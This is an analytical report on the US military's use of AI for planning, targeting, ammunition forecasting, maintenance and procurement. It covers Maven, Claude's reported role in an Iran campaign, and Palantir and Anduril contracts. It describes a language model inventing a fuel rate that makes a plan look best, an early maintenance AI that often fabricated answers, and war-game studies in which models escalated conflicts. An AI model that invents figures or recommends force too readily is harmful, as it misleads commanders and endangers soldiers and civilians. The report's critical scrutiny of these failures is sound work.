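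### Three plans and one invented figure

Suppose a brigade has to move 100 vehicles behind an enemy position and can spare 10,000 gallons of fuel for the move. A language model drafts three plans. Two follow roads the enemy is watching. The third takes a 150-mile route across open country and looks by far the best, because it avoids the enemy and needs only 7,500 gallons.

The model calculated that total from a made-up figure of half a gallon per mile for each vehicle. The brigade's records show 0.8 gallons per mile across country. At that rate, the move needs 12,000 gallons, and the vehicles would run out of fuel after 125 miles, 25 miles short of the objective and deep in enemy territory.

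If the software attaches a source link to every figure, a missing link on the half-gallon fuel figure should raise suspicion. If the link leads to a fuel manual that doesn't contain the number, anyone who opens it will find the error, but a busy officer may see the link and assume that somebody has checked. The worst case is a manual that gives half a gallon for driving on roads, because the figure is real but wrong for this plan, and only a reader who thinks about the terrain will notice.

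A separate calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. If a program takes the model's figures and multiplies 100 vehicles by 150 miles by half a gallon per mile, it will get 7,500 gallons and confirm the plan, even if the fuel rate is invented. That check, which is the kind Donovan needed, would catch a mistake in the multiplication. To catch an invented fuel rate, the program must take the rate from the brigade's records rather than from the draft.

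A logistics officer who knows the vehicles would probably notice that half a gallon is too low, if the officer sees the plan before the commander is committed to it. Asking the officer for an estimate before showing the draft would be better. An officer who has already estimated about 12,000 gallons is likely to challenge a draft that says 7,500, whereas one who sees 7,500 first may find it plausible. This check fails if the officer is asleep, new to the unit or no longer on the staff. Richards and Arrington think AI should allow smaller headquarters, but they warn that removing too much human expertise could make a headquarters less resilient in combat.

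Comparing several plans makes this kind of error more dangerous. The two road plans looked worse partly because their figures were accurate. A staff that picks the most promising of many drafts tends to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is, and this tendency grows with the number of drafts. With 300 options per problem, the staff should expect the most optimistic mistakes near the top of the list. It should therefore check the winning plan more thoroughly than the others, going back to the original records for every input that made it win.

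### Whether models escalate

Some researchers worry that language models will recommend force too readily. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models escalated conflicts unpredictably in war games. That work cautioned against trusting AI with real strategic decisions. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes more recent simulations in which models play the leaders of rival countries in a crisis.

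In a smaller case from the Army War College, Army strategists used Donovan in a July 2025 exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the policy the students finally proposed was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. This was one exercise with an old model, and nobody can say which policy would have worked better. Donovan's output never mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought important but neither the scenario nor the students had brought up.

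Results from games in which a model plays a president don't transfer directly to a brigade staff, where people make the decisions and the model only writes drafts. The risk for a staff is that it starts from an aggressive draft and settles on a "moderate" compromise that is still more aggressive than any plan the staff would have written alone. The Army could test this by giving the same crisis to many staffs, half with a current model's draft and half without, and comparing their final plans. It would have to repeat the test for each new model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes a benchmark for a related problem, the legal and moral risks in models' military decisions.

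### Claude in the Iran campaign

Several news organisations reported that Anthropic's Claude helped with targeting in Operation Epic Fury. The Washington Post made the strongest claim, citing two unnamed people. It reported that, during planning, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026), which reprinted part of the Post's report, also cites two people as saying that Claude and Maven together were in daily use across most of the military.

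The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

Other sources describe a smaller role for Claude. Defense One, relying on the journalist Shashank Joshi, reports that Claude helped coordinate Maven's other parts, as a sort of interface, and did not directly recommend targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents for MSS, and that language models could not yet plan operations or make targeting decisions.

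Pentagon officials have confirmed the use of AI and of MSS, but the specific claims about Claude rest on unnamed sources and journalists' accounts. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools to sift data and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any of the tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later credited MSS by name.

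The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If an analyst asked MSS to find missile batteries near a port, Claude could turn the question into a database search, other software could rank the results, and Claude could then write them up as a list. One witness could accurately say that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested the targets, and another could accurately say that Claude had only summarised some records.

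Even in the smaller role, Claude could affect who gets attacked. If it misread the question, the search would return the wrong sites. If its summary left out a report that a battery had moved, an officer might approve a strike on an empty field or on whoever was there by then.

The claim that language models increased targeting speed fivefold comes from a single anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Katrina Manson's book. The official was well placed to observe the work but belonged to an agency that helped build Maven. CSIS repeats the figure without giving measurements to support it.

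A fivefold speedup is a large claim if it refers to the whole process, because the model would have to remove 80% of the time the work takes. If reading and writing took up half the time, a model that did both instantly would only double the speed. The official may therefore have meant one stage of the work, such as searching documents. The Army could test the claim by giving the same targets to similar teams with and without the model, timing each stage and counting the errors.

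## Supply, ammunition, maintenance and transport

Commercial software now also helps with the supply, maintenance and transport decisions that determine the fuel, shells and working vehicles available to a staff when it plans. Its errors in logistics tend to show up late. A wrong target label is on the screen when an officer approves a strike, but a wrong stock level may stay hidden until a unit runs out, and may never be noticed if the unit has too much.

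| Decision | Data | What the software offers | Who decides | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much to stock | Past use, training calendars, stock counts | A forecast and a point at which to reorder | Ammunition managers, within the commander's priorities | Fewer shortages, less excess, fewer shipments |
| What to repair and when | Manuals, fault reports, sensor readings | Repair instructions; warnings that a part may fail | The mechanic's supervisor | Fewer breakdowns and repeat repairs |
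| Where to send supplies | Stocks, requests, cargo movements | Summaries and proposed deliveries | Logistics and transport staff, within the commander's priorities | More deliveries on time, at a reasonable cost |
| Which forces are ready | Records of people, equipment and training | A picture of what each unit lacks | The unit's commander reports; higher headquarters choose whom to send | Units rated ready can do the job |

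### How much to stock

The Army's peacetime ammunition forecasts have often been far too high. *Moving Munitions and Saving Money* (Thrasher, 2021) reports that units at one of the largest US supply points forecast that they would need 22.1 million rifle rounds a year and drew about 8 million. The site held 6.5 million rounds on average, or about nine months' use, when it could have managed with 2.6 million. The worst 10% of forecasts accounted for 75% of the total gap between rounds forecast and rounds drawn.

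The Army introduced this way of resupplying its bases in 2002 and did not start testing a replacement until June 2020. Excess stock triggers no warning, and units have little reason to lower their forecasts. A unit that requests too little ammunition may lose a week on the firing range, while someone else stores the surplus if it requests too much. The surplus still does harm because it sits at training bases instead of the depots that would supply a war.

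Joint Munitions Command, which stores and ships the military's conventional ammunition, first tried a remedy based on simple arithmetic. Each quarter, it sent two large sites enough ammunition to match their average use over the previous three years, plus 30 days' safety stock. Over three quarterly deliveries, the number of trucks fell by 37% and the tonnage in storage by 22%.

The command then built a machine-learning version, which covered 79 sites in the United States by September 2024. *Joint Munitions Command's resupply model aims to revolutionize ammo logistics* (Feldman, 2025) reports that this version made nearly 27,300 forecasts in eight months and was right 74% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Total Ammunition Management Information System (TAMIS).

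Feldman doesn't say how close a forecast had to be to count as right. That matters a lot if a few very bad forecasts still cause most of the error, because the 26% that the model got wrong could include nearly all of them. The comparison with TAMIS is also too easy, because the three-year average had already cut trucks and storage. The Army should test the model against that average to find out what machine learning adds. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Army was still monitoring the model's performance and had not said whether it would replace the existing system.

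In September 2026 the Army awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million to replace nine ammunition systems with one, according to Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*. The company has 12 months to build the software and will support it for another five years. It is meant to track ammunition from planning and production to the moment someone fires or disposes of it. (Palantir was already a major supplier: U.S. Army (2025) announced the merger of 75 contracts into one agreement with the company.)

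That March, an Army journal had reported that units often based their forecasts on assumptions and past trends instead of their training calendars, and that because the old systems ran separately, a change to the calendar might not reach the people shipping the ammunition. A single system should help most with the second problem. If a battalion moves its live-fire week from May to August, the ammunition request can move with it. The first problem is partly habit, and a unit that pads its requests can still do so in Palantir's software.

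The Army chose Palantir in six weeks, judging bidders partly on their forecasting models and on how well they could support soldiers with poor network connections. The Army can easily measure whether the forecasts improve if it keeps a year of its old forecasts for comparison.

Other ammunition software is changing at the same time. *Enterprise Business Systems* (Christ, 2025) reports that a supply-planning tool reached its first users in July 2025. *US Army fields new system for sweeping munitions planning, management* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first part of another system, TACTMIS, was to replace the retiring TAMIS on 30 October 2026. Whoever oversees these projects will have to establish which system's count is official when two counts differ.

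### A reorder point in peace and in war

Suppose an artillery unit fires 100 rounds a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so it fires between 80 and 120 on about two days in three. A delivery takes nine days to arrive, and the unit wants to be 95% sure its stock will last that long.

It expects to fire 900 rounds in nine days. If heavy and light days fall at random, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation for the whole period is 20 × √9, or 60. A normally distributed quantity stays below its average plus 1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time. The unit should therefore reorder when its stock falls to

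900 + 1.645 × 20 × √9 ≈ 999 rounds.

If combat doubles the rate of fire to 200 rounds a day just as the unit places its order, the 999 rounds last five days. The delivery takes nine, so the unit has no rounds for four days.

A larger safety margin of the same kind would hardly help. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% adds fewer than 90 rounds, which is less than half a day's fire at the new rate. Nine days of combat would take 1,800 rounds, which is 15 standard deviations above what the unit expected. The formula treats such high use as practically impossible because its data come from a period when it never happened. A machine-learning model trained only on peacetime records has the same weakness, even if it accurately predicts how much ammunition next month's training will use.

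*Black on Ammo Green on Forecasting* recommends that artillery planners in a large war forecast by phase of the operation and expected volume of fire, because a constant daily rate works only in some conditions. If the unit in the example expected three days of assault at 200 rounds a day and six quieter days at 100, it would plan to fire 1,200 rounds and reorder when its stock fell to about 1,299. This method requires someone to tell the logistics staff that an assault is coming.

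Software could also send an alert on the evening of the first day at 200 rounds, because that rate is five standard deviations above normal. But the alert would not make the delivery arrive sooner. Unless a faster truck or a neighbouring unit can help, the commander has to make 999 rounds last nine days by firing 111 a day instead of 200. An attack that depended on the higher rate is then impossible, because somebody accepted a reorder point weeks earlier without considering that attack.

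### Ammunition counts in the targeting meeting

The 18th Airborne Corps has tried to get better ammunition counts to the people choosing targets. Its logistics planners used to contact each unit and add up the remaining ammunition by hand just before the targeting meetings. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026), written by two of those planners, describes how they linked MSS to the artillery's fire-control software, which logs the rounds fired in each mission. The link kept failing during an exercise in May 2025, and Palantir engineers had to reconfigure it constantly. It worked throughout an exercise in August.

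A soldier at the gun still types in the type and number of rounds fired. If crews forget to log one round in 20, then after 2,000 rounds the screen would show 100 more than the unit has. In the example above, the software would signal a reorder at 999 when only 899 rounds remained, and the chance of running out before the delivery would rise from 5% to about 50%. Payne and Tan say units must keep using traditional status reports to verify the totals, and the U.S. Army's *Munitions Sustainment* calls manual reports as essential as automated ones.

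Payne and Tan acknowledge two other faults in the corps's forecasts. The tool assumed that every unit would fire its full daily allowance every day, which understates future stocks in a quiet week. It also assumed that every planned delivery would arrive, which overstates stocks once the enemy starts attacking convoys.

Either mistake can affect a strike. If the count of guided rockets is lower than the actual stock, a commander may save them and use a less precise weapon near houses, or call off an attack that the unit could have supported. The saved record of the options an officer saw should therefore include the stock figures.

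The planners now want to base the forecast on the targets themselves. They would put the tables that show how much ammunition each kind of target needs into Palantir's Target Workbench, so that staff could see how much they would probably use before choosing a target. This would partly solve the problem of peacetime data, because the forecast would be based on the plan instead of last year's training.

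But the supply data would then give away part of the plan. Anyone who can read an order for 60 bunker-piercing weapons, for delivery to one airfield by the 14th, can guess roughly what will happen after that date, and where. More people, including drivers, contractors and depot clerks, usually handle an ammunition request than see a target list. An early version of the corps's own tool ran on the military's unclassified network before the staff moved it to the secret one.

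The depot needs the quantities and dates but not the link to the targets, and few people need totals for the whole corps. The Army could test how much its supply data reveal by giving a team of analysts only those data and asking them to work out the plan.

### What to repair and when

Mechanics repairing a tank have traditionally started with a paper manual. The manual for one recent version of the Abrams runs to seven volumes and thousands of pages, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026). In the AI-Assisted Maintenance pilot, mechanics can ask a web application a question, and it finds the relevant passages and gives guidance on the repair.

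*Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army had digitised 200 to 250 manuals for the pilot by October 2026 and that about 4,000 users had given feedback. Most of these users wanted more equipment added or changes to the maintenance procedures. The Army plans to digitise about 7,500 manuals, according to 商傳媒, so the pilot covers roughly 3%.

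The first version often invented answers. Col. Cory Armstead, one of the officers in charge, told Lawrence that the team had simply connected an AI model to a publication and asked it questions. After several attempts, the team had the AI navigate the digitised manuals and take its information directly from them. This should reduce the number of invented bolt settings, though Armstead gave no error rates for either version. It helps less if the mechanic selects the wrong model of tank, because the program may then quote a real instruction from a manual that doesn't apply.

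A supervisor checks the faults that soldiers record and decides what level of repair they need. If the AI can't help, the mechanic can reach a civilian specialist by video or chat. The application also connects to the Army's main logistics system, which supply clerks use to order parts, so a wrong diagnosis can quickly lead to an order for the wrong part. The mistake may go unnoticed until the vehicle returns a month later with the same fault.

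Repeat repairs and time spent are better measures of the AI maintenance application than user feedback. Time matters because the aim is to take "cognitive and administrative burden" off soldiers, according to Nicholaus Saacks, an official quoted in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026). The Army could give the same known faults to two groups of mechanics, one with the application and one with paper manuals, and compare their hours, diagnoses and parts used. It will still need mechanics who can work from paper, because many units lack the devices to run the application. Mechanics will keep learning to use the printed manuals as a backup, and the Army is considering access through soldiers' own phones.

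#### Predicting a breakdown

The Army also wants to predict equipment failures. Mechanics can repair a tyre after it bursts, replace it every 30,000 miles whatever its condition, or use sensors and past records to replace it shortly before it fails. The last approach is called predictive maintenance. Vendors working on the Army's new command network, NGC2, are helping to predict repairs from sensor readings and performance records. Armstead said his maintenance application was moving towards this too, but described it as a "vision".

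The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Military Readiness* (2022). It found that the Army did not regularly use predictive maintenance to replace parts or put off routine work on any of its aircraft, although every Apache and Black Hawk helicopter had the technology. The Army nevertheless reported large benefits, most of them over six years.

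| Equipment | Costs the Army says it avoided | Maintenance hours moved to other work | Fall in cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk helicopter | $215 million | 5,324 | 16% |
| Chinook helicopter | $24 million | 6,237 | 23% |
| Apache helicopter | No figure given | No figure given | 12% |
| About 2,500 trucks | $24 million | No figure given | No figure given |

Labour can explain very little of the Black Hawk figure, since $215 million divided by 5,324 hours is about $40,000 an hour. Most of it must come from parts and from damage the Army thinks it prevented. A cost "avoided" is the difference between what the Army spent and what it believes it would have spent, and nobody can observe the second number. The truck figure is more modest at $1,600 per truck per year, which is below the $2,000 to $12,500 that industry sources claim for commercial trucks.

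The accident cases are more persuasive because the faults could be checked by inspecting the aircraft. Sensors on one Apache detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander said that finding it may have saved two lives. The Army credits predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents in all.

Time savings are also fairly easy to count. A transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 maintenance hours in a year, partly by changing how often it did jobs such as oil changes. To know whether that was a real gain, the Army would have to track the same trucks for several years to see whether they broke down more often.

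None of this shows that the predictions gave the Army more working equipment. Army aviation officials told GAO that they lacked the metric and historical data to show cause and effect, and ground vehicle officials also had too little historical data. GAO made four recommendations to the Army. By January 2026 the Army had carried out two, naming a lead office and writing a plan. According to GAO's record, the Army still had no specific metrics, though it thought it might have them in 2027, and it did not regularly monitor results. The Navy had completed all four equivalent steps for its ships and aircraft by January 2026.

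The accuracy of failure forecasts is hard to measure, partly because a mechanic who replaces a part early removes the chance to see whether it would have failed. The Department of War's Inspector General recommended a standard way to identify parts that mechanics removed because of a forecast. A depot could then take those parts apart and check them for wear. If 70 out of 100 were badly worn, the other 30 were probably false alarms, and the precision of the warnings would be about 70 percent. Counting the breakdowns that came without a warning would show how many failures the software missed.

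False alarms also make people less willing to act on warnings. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance on a ship, the crew did not act on any of the warnings, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy then corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on more of the warnings in a second trial.

A correct warning can prevent a breakdown only if a spare part is available. Predictive maintenance can raise demand for spares at first, because units request a new part before they have a broken one to return for repair. If a brigade learns on Monday that ten engines will fail by Friday but can get only two replacements, it has more time to plan but still faces eight breakdowns.

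### Where to send supplies

During Operation Epic Fury, Transportation Command, the joint headquarters that moves troops and cargo for all the services, tried to build software faster by seating data specialists beside the staff in its operations centre. It asked the specialists for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. They produced about 33 applications in two weeks, all inside MSS, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

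One of them searched State Department cables for news that could affect transport, such as limits on the use of a base or a country's airspace. Another let the commander ask each morning what had happened in the last 24 hours and get a summary of movements and late arrivals in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said four or five people used to spend hours on the same job.

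That saving is plausible, because the work was mainly gathering figures that MSS already held. The cable tool is riskier. If it left out a cable about closed airspace, the staff might not find out until a loaded aircraft had to turn back, so the tool needs the same random checks as the brigade's bot in Louisiana.

The specialists built 33 applications in two weeks, which shows how fast they worked. Some of the tools are still in use, so others presumably were not worth keeping, as one would expect of prototypes built in a day. The command could better judge the tools by the share of cargo that arrived late, which its morning summary already includes. However, the changing pace of the war would complicate any comparison.

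Estimates of transport savings need similar care. *Army logistics integrating new AI, cloud capabilities* (Stone, 2017) reports that in 2017 seven Army analysts were saving about $100 million a year by checking 10% of transport requests and moving goods from aircraft to cheaper transport. Their commander hoped that Watson, IBM's AI product, would check every request. That would not necessarily save ten times as much, because the analysts may already have been checking the most wasteful tenth. Slower transport may also create costs outside the transport budget, such as when a tank stands idle for six weeks because a cheap part was sent by sea.

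Software has begun to propose deliveries in the field. Payne and Tan report that at the 18th Airborne Corps's August 2025 exercise, a system from Rune Technologies used the artillery's record of rounds fired to generate resupply options. Records of past use don't show what each unit will do next. Two artillery units might each have 500 shells left and have fired the same number yesterday, but only one will support tomorrow's attack. Software that has only the stock and firing records would treat them alike. The logistics officer therefore has to know the commander's priorities and check that the proposed plan reflects them.

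### Which forces are ready

Commanders still report their units' readiness, but an officer at a higher headquarters who sees a low rating can look for the cause in Army Vantage, Palantir's platform for the Army's records. If three battalions have too few tanks because they are all waiting for the same type of engine, one urgent order to the manufacturer may solve the problem. The battalions' separate reports would show only the tank shortages, not their shared cause.

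The accuracy of the readiness figures on screen depends on when people enter their data. Suppose a company has 14 tanks and its records show 12 (86%) in working order. If two more break down on Friday afternoon and a clerk doesn't enter the faults until Monday, the screen shows 86% all weekend when the true figure is 71%. A general choosing a unit on Sunday would need to see the date of the last entry beside the percentage.

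The Army would face a harder problem in deciding whether a working tank counts as ready when software forecasts that its engine will probably fail within 40 hours of driving. The tank is ready for a short defence near its base but perhaps not for a long advance. Counting it as ready would hide the risk. Leaving it out would make a unit with good sensors look worse than one with none, and could give commanders a reason to distrust or ignore the warnings.

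Commanders can also raise one unit's readiness rating in ways that lower another's. Mechanics short of a part sometimes take it from another vehicle, and a headquarters could similarly move parts from one unit to another, leaving only the second ready. A platform that ranks units makes this easier. To judge whether Vantage improves readiness, the Army would need to look at total readiness across all units and test some of the ratings, for example by sending units on exercises at short notice and counting the vehicles that arrive and still run a week later. GAO found more recently that long-standing readiness problems remained on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

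A readiness rating also describes a unit at one moment and doesn't show how long it could keep fighting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that his department was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting its logistics with procurement and suppliers, Harper reported. He wanted to be able to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days, and noted that the Pentagon had underestimated the length of past wars. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, 180 days would mean more than 61,000 targets, each needing at least one weapon. A planning system should therefore also show the day on which each unit rated ready would run out of ammunition, fuel and spare parts, and the rate of use assumed in calculating that date.

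## Buying a platform and being able to replace it

Palantir already supplies the Army's targeting and readiness platforms, and under the September 2026 contract it will track ammunition as well. An army that relies on one company for so much needs a realistic way to replace it, because otherwise the company has little reason to lower its prices or make repairs quickly.

### The buyer's choices

An agency that builds its own platform controls the design and can keep the code, but it has to compete with software companies for engineers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing MARS, a data system meant to replace one from the Cold War. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Palantir complained in a legal filing that the agency was wasting public money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. The agency replied that it had built MARS mostly from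 commercial software. Palantir wanted the work, so its criticism of MARS needs independent support, but eight years is a long time to wait for software. If the agency is right, the choice was mainly about who would integrate the commercial software and learn how the parts fit together.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, prefers to pay for a licence and leave development to the supplier. He told a conference in September 2026 that the department was "a commercial-first organization", Croxton reported. A licence spreads the cost of development over many customers and brings regular updates. But the right to use the software ends with the licence, and the customer usually can't hire anyone else to change it. One compromise is "government-purpose rights", which let the government share the code with other contractors for government work but not for commercial sale.

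Sources differ on who owns the Maven Smart System (MSS). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as "owned by the government", but the Pentagon's 2025 contract notice was for "software licenses". *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (Chowdhry, 2024) mentions a "government-owned, Palantir-operated data environment". Most likely, the Pentagon owns the data and licenses the software. If so, it could move its data elsewhere but could not take the software that makes the data useful.

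Buying from a single supplier is fast, and everyone learns the same interface. NATO bought its version of MSS in six months without a competition, one of the quickest purchases in its history, according to Janes. Using several suppliers costs more at first, because someone has to pay for parallel work and make the products work together, but the buyer can compare suppliers and switch to another if one fails.

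The Army often starts with a prototype agreement, known as an "other transaction", which is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. It used one worth $178.4 million for ten TITAN intelligence stations. Nesaw (2024) explains in *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* that such agreements help the Army reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. They also let a buyer test a product before committing to it. The danger is that a successful prototype can become permanent without a new competition. HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a compilation of federal contract records, lists the main MSS contract as a sole-source follow-on to an earlier prototype agreement. A full programme is slower to start and harder to stop, but it has steadier funding.

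### What the contracts are worth

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend, so these figures don't show how much the companies have received.

| Date | Supplier | Ceiling | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Palantir | $480 million | MSS for five combatant commands and the Joint Staff |
| May 2025 | Palantir | Raised to $1.275 billion | More MSS licences under the same contract |
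| July 2025 | Palantir | $10 billion | Palantir's commercial products, for the Army and other Pentagon buyers, over up to ten years |
| March 2026 | Anduril | $20 billion | Anduril's commercial software and hardware, over up to ten years |
| September 2026 | Anduril | $1.8 billion, with a base period of $162.8 million | The NGC2 data layer over five years, starting with I Corps |

The 2024 entry comes from the Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024), which records that the Army asked for one bid and received one. The notices show an original $480 million and an increase of $795 million, which add up to $1.275 billion. The 2025 total of $13 billion given in some reports is a misprint.

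HigherGov gives two figures for the Pentagon's commitments under that contract by September 2025, $293 million and $329 million, each roughly a quarter of the ceiling. A separate contract provides up to $99.8 million for MSS licences and support until September 2029, according to a notice in Defense Daily.

Adding up the ceilings could count some money twice. Feinberg's March 2026 memo moves the MSS contracts into an existing Army agreement, and the Army used the $20 billion agreement when it chose Anduril to lead the NGC2 data layer in June 2026.

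The Army prefers these broad agreements because it was buying the same products repeatedly at different prices. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the Army merged 118 contracts into 14 and, by its own estimate, could save up to $5.3 billion over the life of the first agreements. Agreeing on prices in advance saves months of negotiation, and larger orders get larger discounts.

But a volume discount can also make it expensive to try a rival. Suppose a supplier takes 10% off once orders reach $100 million at list price. The Army pays $90 million for the full amount. If it moves $20 million of that work elsewhere, it loses the discount and pays the first supplier $80 million for the rest. The rival would have to do $20 million worth of work for less than $10 million to save the Army anything. (The rates are invented, since the Army has not published its discount terms.)

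### How Anduril won the NGC2 data layer

The Army set up a better comparison in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In July 2025 it awarded Anduril $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in 11 months (Minadeo, 2025, *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*). It then hired a team led by Lockheed Martin to do similar work for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Anduril's team built its version from scratch, while Lockheed's started from a network the Army had already modernised (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*).

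On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for both divisions. It attributed the choice to ten months of feedback from exercises, but its announcement gave no scores or prices. The choice came a month before the large July exercise that the Army had billed as the culminating test of the prototypes, so that exercise could reveal faults to fix but could not help the Army choose between the two companies.

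Lockheed still leads the overall system in Hawaii and now has to help install its rival's data layer there. According to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026), Anduril's Zach Kramer hoped to finish the change by the end of the year, about six months after the decision. This is the best public example of the Army replacing a data layer, and it is encouraging, but a full test would be harder. The 25th Division had used Lockheed's design for less than a year, and Lockheed kept enough of the work to have a reason to cooperate. If Palantir lost MSS, it would be handing several years of work to a competitor.

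NGC2 becomes harder to replace with each unit that adopts it. III Armored Corps in Texas has begun replacing its older network with NGC2, Lawrence reported. The Army plans to equip all 11 of its divisions within five years, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that he wanted to do it in two or three. The Army asked for $3.7 billion for NGC2 and a related network programme in fiscal 2027 (Munoz, *Pentagon budget 2027*). Ceder (2026) reported in October that the pace still depended on available resources (*Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

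The September contract has a base period worth $162.8 million, which is 9% of its $1.8 billion ceiling. The Army can therefore review Anduril's work in I Corps before spending most of the rest.

### MSS as a program of record

Feinberg's memo also directed that MSS become a program of record, an approved acquisition programme with its own continuing place in the budget. Bloomberg Government reported that he wrote this would provide "stable funding and resourcing". GovConWire's *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record* gave the expected date as the end of the fiscal year, in September 2026.

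The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met that date. In the spring, budget officials wrote that the 2027 increase "reflects transition" of the work to a program of record, but a budget request can't prove that the transition is complete. In October, Terrill described a new licence that opens MSS to every Marine Corps command but did not mention the platform's formal status. Reports that "Maven" has been a program of record since 2023 refer to the part of the wider project that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over, as Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* notes.

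The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a companion platform for managing battles, according to CSIS. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads that sum over five years, but this conflicts with the yearly figures DefenseScoop (2026) lists for the budget line that includes MSS: more than $103 million in 2025, $240 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, then over $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031.

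More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to MSS, according to a DefenseScoop report excerpted in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. If Congress grants the full amount, that one year of funding would exceed the ceiling of the entire five-year contract signed in 2024. It would equal about $15,000 for each of the 100,000 people who were using the platform in September, although the money is presumably meant to give many more people access.

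Steady funding would help commanders, who can't plan around software that might lose its funding next year. It could also protect Palantir from competition, depending on how the Pentagon defines the programme. If the budget line covers any shared map and targeting tools, the Pentagon could spend the money on a better product, but if it names MSS, a rival would first have to persuade the Pentagon to rewrite the programme.

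### How dependence builds up

Data are, in principle, the easiest part to move. The table of buildings from the earlier example, including the disused depot, would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. But a targeting cell also needs the links between the shed, the truck and the intelligence reports, the history of who merged or changed which records, and the rules about who may see them. A supplier could hand over every row and still leave out most of the information the old system held about them.

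The workflows that people build on top of a platform are harder to move. Vincent (2025) reported that by May 2025 MSS had users across more than 35 software tools belonging to the services and commands. The Marines have since replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application, and Transportation Command added dozens more applications during the Iran campaign. Each may save hours of work, but an application made with Palantir's no-code tools probably won't run anywhere else, and the sergeant who made it may have moved to another post. A headquarters that doesn't keep a list of these applications won't find out about some of them until they stop working.

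Users would also have to unlearn habits. If each of 100,000 people needed one eight-hour day to learn a replacement, the training would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years. The Army is adding to its investment in MSS training by putting the platform into its schools. That is sensible if officers will use it in war, and it would be even more useful if they also learned how the software works, since that knowledge would carry over to a replacement.

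A new supplier then has to wait for security approval. Stanley called the authority to operate on Pentagon networks one of the "clear bottlenecks" and said the full process, from a public call for proposals to that authority, could take 18 months. The time needed to choose a vendor had fallen from months to "single-digit days", so most of the remaining delay must come from other steps. When the Pentagon tried to replace Claude on its classified networks, Undersecretary Emil Michael admitted that he couldn't simply turn on other models.

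Rights to the code determine who may repair or extend the old system in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office reviewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles and found that long-term support became far more expensive when contractors kept sole control of repair information, according to Fox News. In several cases, earlier access to that information would have given the Pentagon more choices, including for software fixes.

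Congress dropped the stronger "right to repair" language from a previous defence bill, but both armed services committees returned to the subject for fiscal 2027. *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (Breaking Defense, 2026) covers the House committee's version. Defense Daily reported that the Senate committee's version would make government-purpose rights the default, but the provision refers to software delivered under purchases of *noncommercial* products. Palantir and Anduril sell their products to the Army as commercial, so the rule might not cover the platforms the Army depends on most.

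Even full rights would not make a platform easy to replace. Another company's engineers would need some months to learn the code before soldiers could safely rely on their changes.

### Claims of openness

The Army and its suppliers say they want to avoid this kind of lock-in. The U.S. Army (2026) pledged that its Anduril agreement "will not substitute for competition on any future programs". Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software. According to Albon, Palantir's Shannon Clark told reporters in 2024 that the company wanted MSS to accept any new sensor or AI tool the government bought. Palantir also says its software can work with many language models.

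The Army is paying nine companies $93.6 million for a year's work on NGC2 applications, and it has kept a solicitation open, with regular decision points, so that new firms can join. A small company with a good planning tool has a better chance of winning work than it would if every vendor had to build its own network.

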